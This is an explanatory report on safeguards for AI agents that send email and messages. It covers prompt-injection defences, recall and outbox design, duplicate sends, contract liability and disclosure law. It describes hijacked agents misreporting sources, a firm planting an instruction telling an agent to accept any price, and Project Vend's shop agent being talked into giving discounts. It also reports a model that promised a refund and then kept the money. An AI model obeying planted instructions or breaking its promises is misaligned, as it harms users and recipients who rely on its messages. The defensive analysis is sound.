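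The system then makes up to three checks. It first compares the pattern of actions and sources with earlier legitimate runs, which settles the clear cases. In unclear cases, it allows an action if the sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the rest by comparing the action with what the user asked for.

In tests on two existing benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. If a user sent 200 messages a month, each in its own run, the system would wrongly block about ten. That would be tolerable if it asked the user about each one, but not if the messages silently failed to send.

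One weakness is that the agent itself reports the source of each value it uses, and a hijacked agent might report it wrongly. Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust these reports on their own. For email addresses, software can instead search for the exact address in the user's request, the address book and everything the agent has read. If the address appears nowhere, the model has probably invented it, and the software should refuse to send the message.

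An address from an untrusted source can still be correct, however. When the tenant says "find three heating firms and write to them", the addresses have to come from websites the tenant doesn't control. The software can't distinguish a firm's genuine contact page from a planted one by its origin alone, but it can show the tenant the source next to the address. Showing the source also adds a check that is missing from automated review like Anthropic's, where the reviewing model doesn't see the pages the agent has read.

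The main defences cover different mistakes:

| Check | Too much information | Wrong recipient | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting before sending | Removes many leaks, but fewer when the recipient presses for details | No effect | May remove private data from the message, but doesn't stop it |
| Recipient checks | Keep private text away from unknown addresses | Catch rivals in one thread, an unexpected reply-all and near-identical addresses | Stop messages to strangers, but not to approved contacts |
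| Tracing the address | No effect on the text | Catches invented addresses, but not the wrong Martin from the address book | Catches many addresses that an attacker supplied |

An agent that handles real mail needs to check and trace the recipients, rewrite the email, and then get the user's confirmation. The recipients should come first because checking and tracing them takes little effort, and because nobody can judge whether an email reveals too much without knowing who will read it. Confirmation has to come last because if the agent rewrote the email afterwards, the heating firm would receive a text that the tenant had never seen.

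## Delaying, recalling and correcting messages

Some mistakes get past every check, and the user only notices them after the agent has acted. A message still waiting in the agent's own software is easy to stop, but once it reaches someone else's mailbox, the sender has few options, and most of them depend on the company that runs that mailbox.

### Why a sent email can't be taken back

Email's command for abandoning a message, RSET, works only while one mail server is passing the message to another. The sending server can issue it to make the receiving server discard what it has so far, but according to Klensin, RSET has no effect once the receiving server has acknowledged the complete message. Closing the connection also cancels a transfer in progress but not a finished one. None of the standard's basic commands can withdraw a message that the other server has accepted.

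Gmail's "Undo Send" works by briefly delaying an email before sending it. Users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* tells its Gmail users that there is no other way to recall an email after that. Half a minute helps someone who spots a typo just after pressing "Send", but it does little for a tenant who finds out an hour later what their agent wrote. Google describes the feature as a button in Gmail's own window, so an agent that sends through the Gmail API presumably doesn't get the delay.

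Outlook's recall feature really does delete delivered email. It can do this because Microsoft runs the recipient's mailbox as well as the sender's, and it works only under the conditions in Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*:

| Where the email is | Can the sender recall it? |
|---|---|
| Unread, in a colleague's cloud mailbox | Yes |
| Already read by the colleague | Yes, unless an administrator has turned this off |
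| Forwarded by the colleague, by hand or with an inbox rule | Not the forwarded copy |
| In a mailbox under a legal hold | Yes, but legal searches will still find it |
| With another provider, such as Gmail | No |

Until recently, senders could recall messages only within their own organization. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* announced an extension to other organizations that use Microsoft 365, with a rollout planned for August and September 2026. The receiving organization has to enable it and add the sender's organization to an allowlist, according to AdminDroid, a company that makes Microsoft 365 management software. This suits companies that work together closely, but it won't help the tenant, because a heating firm won't add a private customer to its allowlist.

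By default, Outlook lets a sender recall a message for up to a year and doesn't alert the recipients (Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*). A successful recall doesn't remove the need for a correction, because a colleague who read a wrong figure before the email disappeared may still have the figure in their notes.

### Deleting and editing chat messages and posts

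Chat services and social networks run both ends of the conversation, so they can offer more. The companies had set the limits below by the years shown. These limits change, so a developer should check them before relying on them.

| Service | Deleting for everyone | Editing | What can stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | A little over two days (2022) | 15 minutes (2023) | A notice that the sender deleted something |
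| iMessage | 2 minutes (2022) | 15 minutes, up to five times (2022) | Earlier versions of an edited message; the original on devices with older software |
| Slack | Depends on the workspace's settings | Depends on the workspace's settings | Copies in the company's exports or archives |
| X | At any time | One hour, for paying subscribers (2023) | Earlier versions of an edited post; other people's screenshots |

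On any of these services, the recipient's phone may already have shown the text in a notification. Someone can read it on a locked screen without opening the conversation.

These limits are for people using the app. A program that sends messages through a company's official interface may have fewer functions, so a developer who is counting on deletion should test it with the account the agent will use. Agents like ChatGPT can now send iMessages from a Mac, and a user who looks away after approving one will probably miss the two-minute limit for unsending it.

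### A false statement can be corrected, a leaked secret can't

Deleting a message removes a record, but it doesn't make the recipient forget what they read or reverse anything they did as a result.

If a tenant's agent gives a heating firm the wrong street, it should send a second message with the right one rather than delete the first. Deleting the message wouldn't correct an address the engineer may have already copied down, and the firm would lose the evidence of where the mistake came from. If the engineer has already set off, the tenant should phone, and may owe the firm something for the wasted trip.

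Now suppose the agent tells the firm that the tenant could pay up to £600. This is true, so there is nothing to correct, and the firm will quote with that figure in mind. Deleting the message quickly is worth trying, because the firm may not have read it yet. If it has, the tenant can ask the firm to ignore the figure, or get a quote from another firm.

A good correction goes to everyone who got the original, in the same conversation if possible. It puts the wrong statement next to the right one and includes instructions for anyone who has already acted on the mistake. A correction is also a new message, so it needs the same checks as the original, and a person should supervise an agent that is sending one to many people.

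In programming, a compensating action is one that repairs an earlier action. The idea comes from databases, where a long job can be split into steps, each with an operation that reverses its side effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to agents and notes that common agent frameworks offer only limited support for managing the side effects of failures. For the boiler, the agent's software could store the firm's cancellation number and deadline when it books the slot, so that they are ready if the booking has to be cancelled.

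The software also has to identify who needs a correction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If a price came from an outdated spreadsheet, the software could list every email that used that price. Developers will mostly have to build this themselves, because only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way of rolling back.

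### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

The figure comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that developers' applications made through Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call using context such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, so some of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls may have been tests in which no customer got an email.

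The 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, most of which agents make to read and edit things. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where one task can involve hundreds of small edits. If an agent makes 40 calls to get a boiler repaired, and three of them send emails to heating firms, 7.5% of its calls are irreversible. The 0.8% figure therefore supports the idea that stopping an agent before irreversible actions would interrupt few of its steps, but it doesn't show that such actions are rare for an agent whose job is writing to people.

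Some of these agents were not closely supervised. When Anthropic had Claude rate from 1 to 10 how independently agents were acting, sending meeting reminders to participants scored 7.6, among the highest of any group of actions. The reminders scored only 1.7 for risk, which seems fair.

### Undo and damage limits in GoEX

Some designers would rather let the agent act and have the user judge the result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to check what an agent has done than what it proposes to do. Their software, also called GoEX, supports this in two ways.

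GoEX pairs each reversible action with an action that undoes it. The developer can supply these pairs, or a model can suggest them. GoEX records whether each suggested undo worked, with the aim that the model gets each one wrong at most once. The paper's example is deleting a Slack message the agent has sent. A deletion function might accept a number of messages to delete, however, and the wrong number would remove other people's messages.

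When an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the possible damage, mainly by restricting the agent's access. The user might let the agent read email but not send it, or GoEX might supply login details only for a service that the user's request mentions. A request to send a Slack message would then give the agent no access to the user's bank.

*GoEX* is a design paper and reports no tests of how well its approach works. Its definition of undo is too loose for messages, because deleting a Slack message restores the channel but a colleague who has read it still knows what it said. Its main limit for email amounts to not sending any, which is safe but stops the agent from doing the task. A hold period or a cap on volume limits the damage while still letting the agent send.

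### An outbox with a hold period

An outbox is a queue between the agent and the mail service. The agent's tool call puts a message in the queue, and a separate program sends it later. Until then, the user can change or delete the message without any recipient knowing.

The simplest outbox holds each message for a fixed time, then sends it unless the user cancels it. Unlike a confirmation, a hold requires no action from the user, so it suits routine messages that the agent may send without asking. A ten-minute hold is reasonable for a price enquiry but far too long for "I'm at the door". Users can only cancel a message if they know it is being held, so the software should notify them when the hold starts and keep messages written at 3 a.m. until morning.

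An outbox can also hold messages until a particular event occurs. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's emails until the rest of the task has succeeded. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

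They tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed or timed out:

| Method | Wrong emails that went out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Repairing the damage afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring the agent to an earlier state | 200 |
| Holding emails until the task succeeds (Atomix) | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods that held emails back let none of the wrong ones through either, so the benefit comes more from the hold than from anything specific to Atomix. The benefit depends on correctly labelling the tools that need a hold. When Mohammadi and colleagues mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 got out.

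Atomix catches failures that software can detect, but if the bookings all succeed and the email gives the wrong date, the email still goes out. Developers can add their own check just before release, such as comparing every date in the email with the booking.

As with confirmations, the software has to tell the agent what happened to each message. Atomix reports a held email as queued, not sent.

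### Duplicate sends

A timeout doesn't show whether the mail service sent the message, so retrying may send the recipient a duplicate, while giving up may leave them with no email at all. The agent's software can retry safely by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request, as Nylas' sample code does. The software creates and stores the key before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry. If the service has already sent a message with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of sending another email.

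The software, not the model, must supply the key. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can resume from an earlier state after a crash. The restored agent doesn't remember what it did after the checkpoint, so it writes its request again with a new key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that used such keys to reject repeated transfers. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restored agent and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. They also collected reports of repeated or leftover actions from 12 agent frameworks, including a report of an agent that sent its emails again.

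An agent restored to an earlier state may resend an email it has already sent. The outbox can catch the repeat by storing a key that describes the job, such as "boiler enquiry, second firm", which restoring the agent can't erase. This is more reliable than comparing the text of the two emails, because the model may word the second one differently. Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and having a model compare new requests with the log after a restore. The system would return the old result if the purpose was the same and block the request if, for example, the recipient had changed. They hadn't yet built it, and the model comparing the requests could make mistakes.

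Some mail services don't accept these keys. If the agent's software is allowed to read the mailbox, it can check the "Sent" folder before trying again.

### An example: 500 emails with the wrong price

One of the heating firms also has an agent. The firm asks it to offer 500 customers a boiler service for £90, but the agent writes £9.

If the agent sends everything at once, 500 people have the wrong price within minutes. Suppose instead that the outbox releases batches of 20, and holds each batch for ten minutes after the previous one has left. The first batch goes out after 10 minutes and the 25th after 250, or a little over four hours. The damage then depends on when somebody stops the queue:

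| Minutes until somebody stops it | Wrong emails, all at once | Wrong emails, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0 |
| 25 | 500 | 40 |
| 75 | 500 | 140 |
| 250 or more | 500 | 500 |

After 25 minutes, the firm has to write 40 corrections instead of 500, and those 40 customers may insist on the £9 price. Contract law determines whether the firm has to honour it.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of small batches, because it assumes that somebody notices the mistake equally soon either way. A small batch reaches fewer people who might report it. Suppose each customer has a 2% chance of writing back promptly to ask whether £9 is right. About ten of 500 customers would do so, but there is only a 33% chance that any of the first 20 would.

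The firm therefore shouldn't leave it to customers to find the mistake. Software can compare the price in every email with the price list before the first batch goes out. This check costs almost nothing and would have caught this error. For mistakes that software can't recognize, a member of staff should read a few of the emails during the first hold. It would also be safer for the other 480 emails to wait for that person's approval instead of a timer. If everyone is out fixing boilers, the offer goes out late, but at most 20 customers see the wrong price.

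## Promises and contracts made in an agent's messages

An agent's email may create an obligation for the firm as well as convey facts, such as a boiler's model number. If an agent emails 500 customers offering a boiler service for £9, the firm may have to provide the service at that price to anyone who accepts.

The philosopher J. L. Austin described this kind of language in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says "I bet you sixpence" is making a bet by saying the words, not reporting one. A promise lets the other person hold the speaker to it, and an acceptance turns an offer into a contract. An apology admits a wrong, and a resignation can end a job even if the writer later regrets it.

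Austin noticed that such acts can go wrong in two ways. Some fail completely, as when a person tries to resign from a job they don't have. Others are insincere but still count, such as a promise the speaker never meant to keep.

### Whose promise is it?

Suppose the tenant's agent writes to a heating firm, "I'll send you photos of the boiler by five." On one view, the agent has only passed on the tenant's promise, as a letter would. John Searle, who developed Austin's ideas in *Speech Acts* (1969), argued that making a promise means taking on an obligation. An AI agent owns nothing, nobody can sue it, and it loses nothing if the photos never arrive, so it is hard to see how it could take on an obligation. Unlike the writer of a letter, though, the tenant may not know that the promise exists, because the agent decided to offer the photos, set the deadline and chose the words.

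The other view is that the agent makes the promise itself. It chose the terms, and only the agent will keep or break them, since the tenant does not plan to send anything at five. Doubts about whether a model can intend anything do not refute this view, because an insincere promise is still a promise. The main objection is that a promise is worth little if nobody is accountable for it.

The first view works better for anything involving money or the tenant's own conduct, because the firm needs a person it can hold to the bargain. The second is more useful to a developer. An agent may not remember in a new session what it promised in the last one, so its software should record every promise about the agent's own actions, with the deadline, and warn the user if the agent misses it.

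Apologies fit neither view well. The user who doubted that an apology from Claude would win back a client had a point, since the client would want to know that a person was sorry.

### Authority, and the law on electronic agents

Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts for someone else, such as a letting agent. Such a representative can bind the person they represent through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is the permission the person represented has given. Apparent authority arises when the conduct of the person represented leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative has permission. The representative can't create it just by claiming to have permission. For example, if a shop owner puts someone behind the counter but privately forbids discounts, a customer who gets a discount can normally keep it.

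An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules don't strictly apply to it. Legislators have reached similar results by treating it as a tool. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

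The official comments explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes the machine's messages to the person using it. A tenant in Ohio therefore couldn't escape a contract merely by showing that they never saw the email. The drafters were thinking of computers that reorder stock within set limits. But they foresaw that AI might let machines act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to take that into account.

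Section 10 protects people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If a customer orders 1,000 parts instead of 100 and the agent gives them no chance to correct the number, the customer can cancel the order if they report the error promptly, return what they received and have not benefited from it. A firm can avoid this by having its agent repeat the order and ask the customer to confirm it. The section gives no similar protection to someone whose own agent made the mistake, who usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

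In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, known as UNCITRAL, approved a model law for contracts that automated systems make (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL drafted it with AI in mind, and it covers systems that don't always respond in the same way. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't disown the action solely because it was unexpected.

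Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this rule. The other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. UNCITRAL's guide also separates attribution from liability, so an email can count as the tenant's without settling what the tenant owes. The tenant may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

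An American appeals court took a similar approach in a case that wasn't about contracts. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person who directs an AI agent to access a password-protected website is responsible for that access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026).

Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for companies that contract through automated systems. The May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. The institute adopted separate rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

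### Air Canada's chatbot

A message can cost the operator money even if it doesn't form a contract. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but got no refund.

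In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, in which a business carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers didn't have to check one page against another.

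Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a clear contract term could have protected it.

The legal scholar Steve Hedley called the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Other courts don't have to follow it, but they would probably agree that a company can't blame its own chatbot.

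### A car dealer's chatbot

A 2026 dispute at a Canadian car dealership involved something closer to a contract. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his BMW back to BMW Toronto, and the dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered C$27,162.79. Quinn had confused the amount he still owed on the car with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). Giacomelli asked for C$28,000. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later, a salesperson called to revoke the offer.

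The dealership then offered C$20,000. UCDA, a car dealers' association, thought there was no contract, because Giacomelli had made a counteroffer instead of accepting. That seems right about Quinn's first offer. But Giacomelli could have argued that "sounds reasonable" accepted his counteroffer, and the dealership could have answered that "lock in" meant the deal had not yet been made. Nobody had to settle the question, because the dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it.

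### When the price is obviously wrong

The leading case on mistakes by trading software comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) traced what went wrong in April 2017:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs, which could then no longer see outside market prices.
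2. That program stopped placing normal orders, so there were few left on the exchange.
3. Quoine's system wrongly concluded that two customers might not be able to repay their loans, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.
4. The best price came from B2C2's program, which fell back on a preset figure of 10 bitcoins per Ether when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04.

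B2C2 made 13 trades at around 250 times the market price and received about 3,093 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake.

The court ruled for B2C2 on the contract by four judges to one, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) also notes. Nobody had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and each trade. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the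 exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

The majority's test applies to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Language models often give different outputs, and nobody at the heating firm programmed its agent to write "£9". A court would need a different test, perhaps based on what the firm knew when it set up the agent. But the majority's point about timing should still apply. Someone who learns that their agent is profiting from other people's mistakes and leaves it running can't rely on having been innocent at the start.

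The firm's customers are people, so a court can ask what they knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed, the sellers didn't have to honour the price they offered because the buyer could not reasonably have believed they meant it. A new boiler for £9 would be an obvious mistake, but a £9 boiler service could pass for a promotion, which makes it harder for the firm to refuse. If the firm's email was only an advertisement inviting customers to book, the firm could turn down the bookings.

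### What a shopkeeping agent promised

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. It announced that it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. It also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

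In the second phase, with newer models, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive supported the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius's ordinary promises became more reliable once it had to research the cost and delivery time before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic.

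Checking a promise beforehand doesn't ensure that the agent keeps it. In a simulated vending business that Andon Labs reported on in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer it would refund a small purchase and then decided to keep the money. All these models are now out of date, and many of the shop's customers were testing what the agent would agree to, so the results don't show how often an agent would make bad promises in an ordinary business. Software can still compare promised refunds with actual payments at the end of each day.

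### "Tuesday at 480 pounds is fine"

A heating firm emails a tenant, "We can replace the fan on Tuesday for £480." The tenant's agent replies, "Tuesday at 480 pounds is fine." English courts ask what a reasonable firm would understand the reply to mean, and a reasonable firm would read this one as an acceptance. The tenant and the firm are therefore probably both bound. The agent isn't bound, and normally the company that made it isn't either. The landlord isn't a party to the contract, so if the lease makes the landlord responsible for repairs, the tenant would have to try to recover the money from the landlord separately.

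If the firm had written "fan replacements usually cost around £480", there might have been no offer to accept. The agent's reply would then be at most an offer from the tenant, who could withdraw it until the firm accepted it.

Once a contract exists, a correction sent an hour later doesn't cancel it. An acceptance email that arrives during office hours probably takes effect on arrival, even if nobody has opened it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* has a similar rule on when a message counts as received. Recalling the email would remove the firm's copy but wouldn't cancel the agreement. British consumers can often cancel a purchase made at a distance within 14 days, but that right generally doesn't cover an urgent repair visit they asked for.

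The tenant should still write at once. The firm may agree to cancel the booking, and if it doesn't, it can claim only what it has lost. If it hasn't ordered the fan and gives the slot to another customer, its loss may be almost nothing.

Now suppose the tenant had set a limit of £400. Whether it helps depends mostly on what the firm knew:

| Situation | Is the tenant probably bound at £480? |
|---|---|
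| The tenant told only the agent about the limit | Yes, because the firm had no way of knowing |
| The tenant told the firm that any price above £400 needed a phone call from them | No, because the firm knew that the agent couldn't agree to £480 |
| The firm hid an instruction in its email telling the agent to accept any price | No, because the firm can't benefit from its own deception |

In the first row, it also matters which mailbox the agent uses. If it writes from a separate address that identifies it as the agent, a careful firm might ask what it is allowed to agree to, though the firm could still reasonably assume that it is allowed to book a repair.

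### Wording that leaves the decision to the user

An agent can keep the Tuesday slot open without accepting it: "Thank you. Tuesday would work. I'll ask the tenant about the £480, and they will confirm by phone. Please don't order any parts until then." The last sentence matters because a firm trying to be helpful may take a friendly reply as enough reason to start work.

The agent should state its limits in the first email, before there is anything to dispute. One sentence is enough: "I can ask for prices and suggest times, but only the tenant can accept a quote, and they will do that by phone." The phone call matters if the agent and the tenant share a mailbox, because the firm can't tell which of them wrote "yes". The agent also has to stick to the limit. If it accepts three small jobs by email and the tenant pays for all of them, the firm can reasonably conclude that the limit no longer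 applies.

A business can protect itself in a similar way. Quinn could have given its figure as an estimate and told Giacomelli that a manager had to approve any purchase.

Software can hold a message for the user if it contains a phrase that often changes what people owe each other:

| Phrases that need a person | What they may do |
|---|---|
| "That's fine", "Go ahead", "Confirmed", "Sounds reasonable" | Accept an offer |
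| "We'll refund you", "I guarantee", "You'll have it by Friday" | Make a promise that the recipient relies on |
| "I'm sorry, that was our fault" | Admit a mistake that the user may want to dispute |
| "I resign", "I'm giving notice", "Please cancel" | End a job, a tenancy or a contract |
| "That settles it", "I won't take this further" | Give up a claim |

A list like this will stop some harmless messages and miss some important ones. For example, "That's fine" commits the tenant to very little if the firm only asked to ring back after lunch. A model can distinguish harmless replies from important ones, but only if its input includes the message that the agent is answering. The check should cover reactions as well as text. In 2023 a Saskatchewan court held that a farmer had accepted a contract to sell flax by replying with a thumbs-up emoji.

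## Telling people that an AI is writing

An email that says "only the tenant can accept a quote" will puzzle a heating firm if the email seems to come from the tenant. The limit makes sense only if the firm knows that an AI wrote the email on the tenant's behalf.

### Four ways an agent can sign

Suppose the tenant is called Priya Shah. Her agent could write to people in four ways:

| The agent writes as | Example | Is it impersonation? |
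|---|---|---|
| The user | "Best wishes, Priya Shah" | Not of Priya, who agreed to it, but the recipient may be mistaken about who is writing |
| The user's assistant | "I'm an AI agent writing for Priya Shah" | No, unless it poses as a human assistant |
| Itself | "Boilerbot, an AI agent" | No, but the recipient may not know who is responsible |
| Someone who didn't agree to it | An email signed with a neighbour's name | Yes, even if every word is true |

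Managers have long signed letters that a secretary wrote, and the letter is still the manager's because the manager read it and chose to send it. Likewise, an email that the agent drafts is Priya's own message if she reads it and sends it. But if the agent sends emails she hasn't seen and answers the replies, the firm thinks it is talking to Priya when she may not know about the conversation.

A shared mailbox makes it hard for the firm to notice when an AI is writing. Priya might write on Monday and her agent on Tuesday, using the same name and address, with the same earlier emails quoted below. A label on the agent's first email doesn't help much if she later writes a few lines herself and the agent takes over again. The sending software should therefore label every message the agent sends, rather than relying on the model to add the label.

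Some mailboxes also belong to two people. If Priya shares a family address with her partner Tom and asks the agent to complain to the landlord, the agent may sign the email "Priya and Tom". It has Priya's permission to write for her, but by adding Tom's name it impersonates him. An agent should sign only for the person who gave the instruction.

### A birthday, a job application and a death

If Priya writes a birthday message to a friend and asks her agent to send it the next morning, the message needs no AI label, because the words are hers. But if the agent notices the date, writes the message and sends it without telling her, the friend will wrongly believe that Priya remembered. Adding "an AI wrote this" would be honest, but it would take away the point of the message. The agent would do better to remind Priya of the birthday and let her write the message.

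A job application is different because the employer uses it to judge the applicant. Many applicants get help with the wording, and Priya can send a letter written with the agent's help as her own if she has checked every claim in it and the employer allows AI help. The agent shouldn't answer a written test or an interviewer's questions in her name, because the employer would be assessing the agent instead of her. It can arrange the interview if it says it is an AI acting for her, since the employer isn't judging her on scheduling.

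Disclosing that an AI wrote a condolence note can make things worse. In February 2023, staff at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a fatal shooting at another university, with a line at the end crediting ChatGPT for the wording. Students were upset, and an associate dean apologized. The students wanted to hear from someone who cared about what had happened. Priya should write the note herself, though an agent can find the address and the date of the funeral.

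The user needs to consider what the recipient will infer from the message. A price enquiry shows only that somebody wants a price, so a labelled agent can send it without misleading anyone. But if a message matters because a particular person wrote it, one written by an agent can't replace it, even with a label.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. It didn't postpone this one. The only extra time under Article 50 was for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December (the European Commission's *Transparency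 obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*).

Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly, including those who are not its users, learn that it is an AI. The provider is the company or other body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider can't predict when its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This includes contact with someone who represents a company, such as whoever reads a heating firm's enquiries.

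The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The part about naming the person behind the agent is more open to challenge, because Article 50(1) mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI.

Several details matter for email:

- **Human review.** Text that a person has properly reviewed and sent needs no disclosure, if that person is the one mainly conducting the exchange. The mere possibility that a human could step in isn't enough. Priya's own emails from the drafts folder should therefore be exempt, but an email that leaves an outbox after ten minutes because she didn't cancel it probably isn't. A confirmation that she accepts without reading would be hard to defend as proper review.
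- **Obvious cases.** Providers needn't disclose what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits this to cases with almost no doubt left, and people's general awareness that agents exist doesn't count. A well-written email from an ordinary address would not qualify.
- **Wording and position.** One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. It considers the word "assistant" too vague, and it rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions or in hidden data.
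- **Timing.** One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The agent must also identify itself if somebody asks what it is or seems confused about it.

Priya has no duty under Article 50, because the act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The provider still has a duty, whoever uses the agent. A provider that let users remove the label with one click would therefore be taking a risk, although the guidelines don't discuss such a setting.

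A heating firm that uses an agent to answer customers is a deployer, the act's term for someone who uses an AI system professionally. Deployers' own duties under Article 50 concern deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorization and published text on matters of public interest. The provider is responsible for making sure customers are told that an AI is writing an ordinary email to them. If the firm develops its own agent and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider.

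A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone affected, including a recipient who has never used the agent, can complain to the national authority.

### US state laws protect customers more than companies

American bot laws mostly place the duty to disclose on whoever uses the bot. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares several of them, and Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* adds detail on Maine and Utah.

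| State | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone using a bot to mislead people about its identity and deceive them about the message, in order to affect a sale or an election | Disclosure removes liability under the law |
| Maine | Anyone using a bot in trade with a consumer | If the consumer might think it is human |
| New Jersey | Anyone using a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate | At the start |
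| Utah | Sellers using generative AI with consumers | If the consumer clearly asks; regulated professionals must disclose at the start of high-risk interactions |

These laws would do little for a heating firm that gets an email from Priya's agent. The Maine and Utah laws protect consumers, and here the consumer is Priya. If the firm's agent wrote to her, Maine's law could apply, and she wouldn't have to prove that the agent had misled anyone.

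California's law, in force since 2019, is especially narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it applies only if the sender intends to mislead people about the bot's identity and to deceive them about the content. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account on which none or almost none of the activity is a person's, according to Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots*. Priya's mailbox contains many emails she wrote herself, so it may not be a "bot" even when an agent sends from it.

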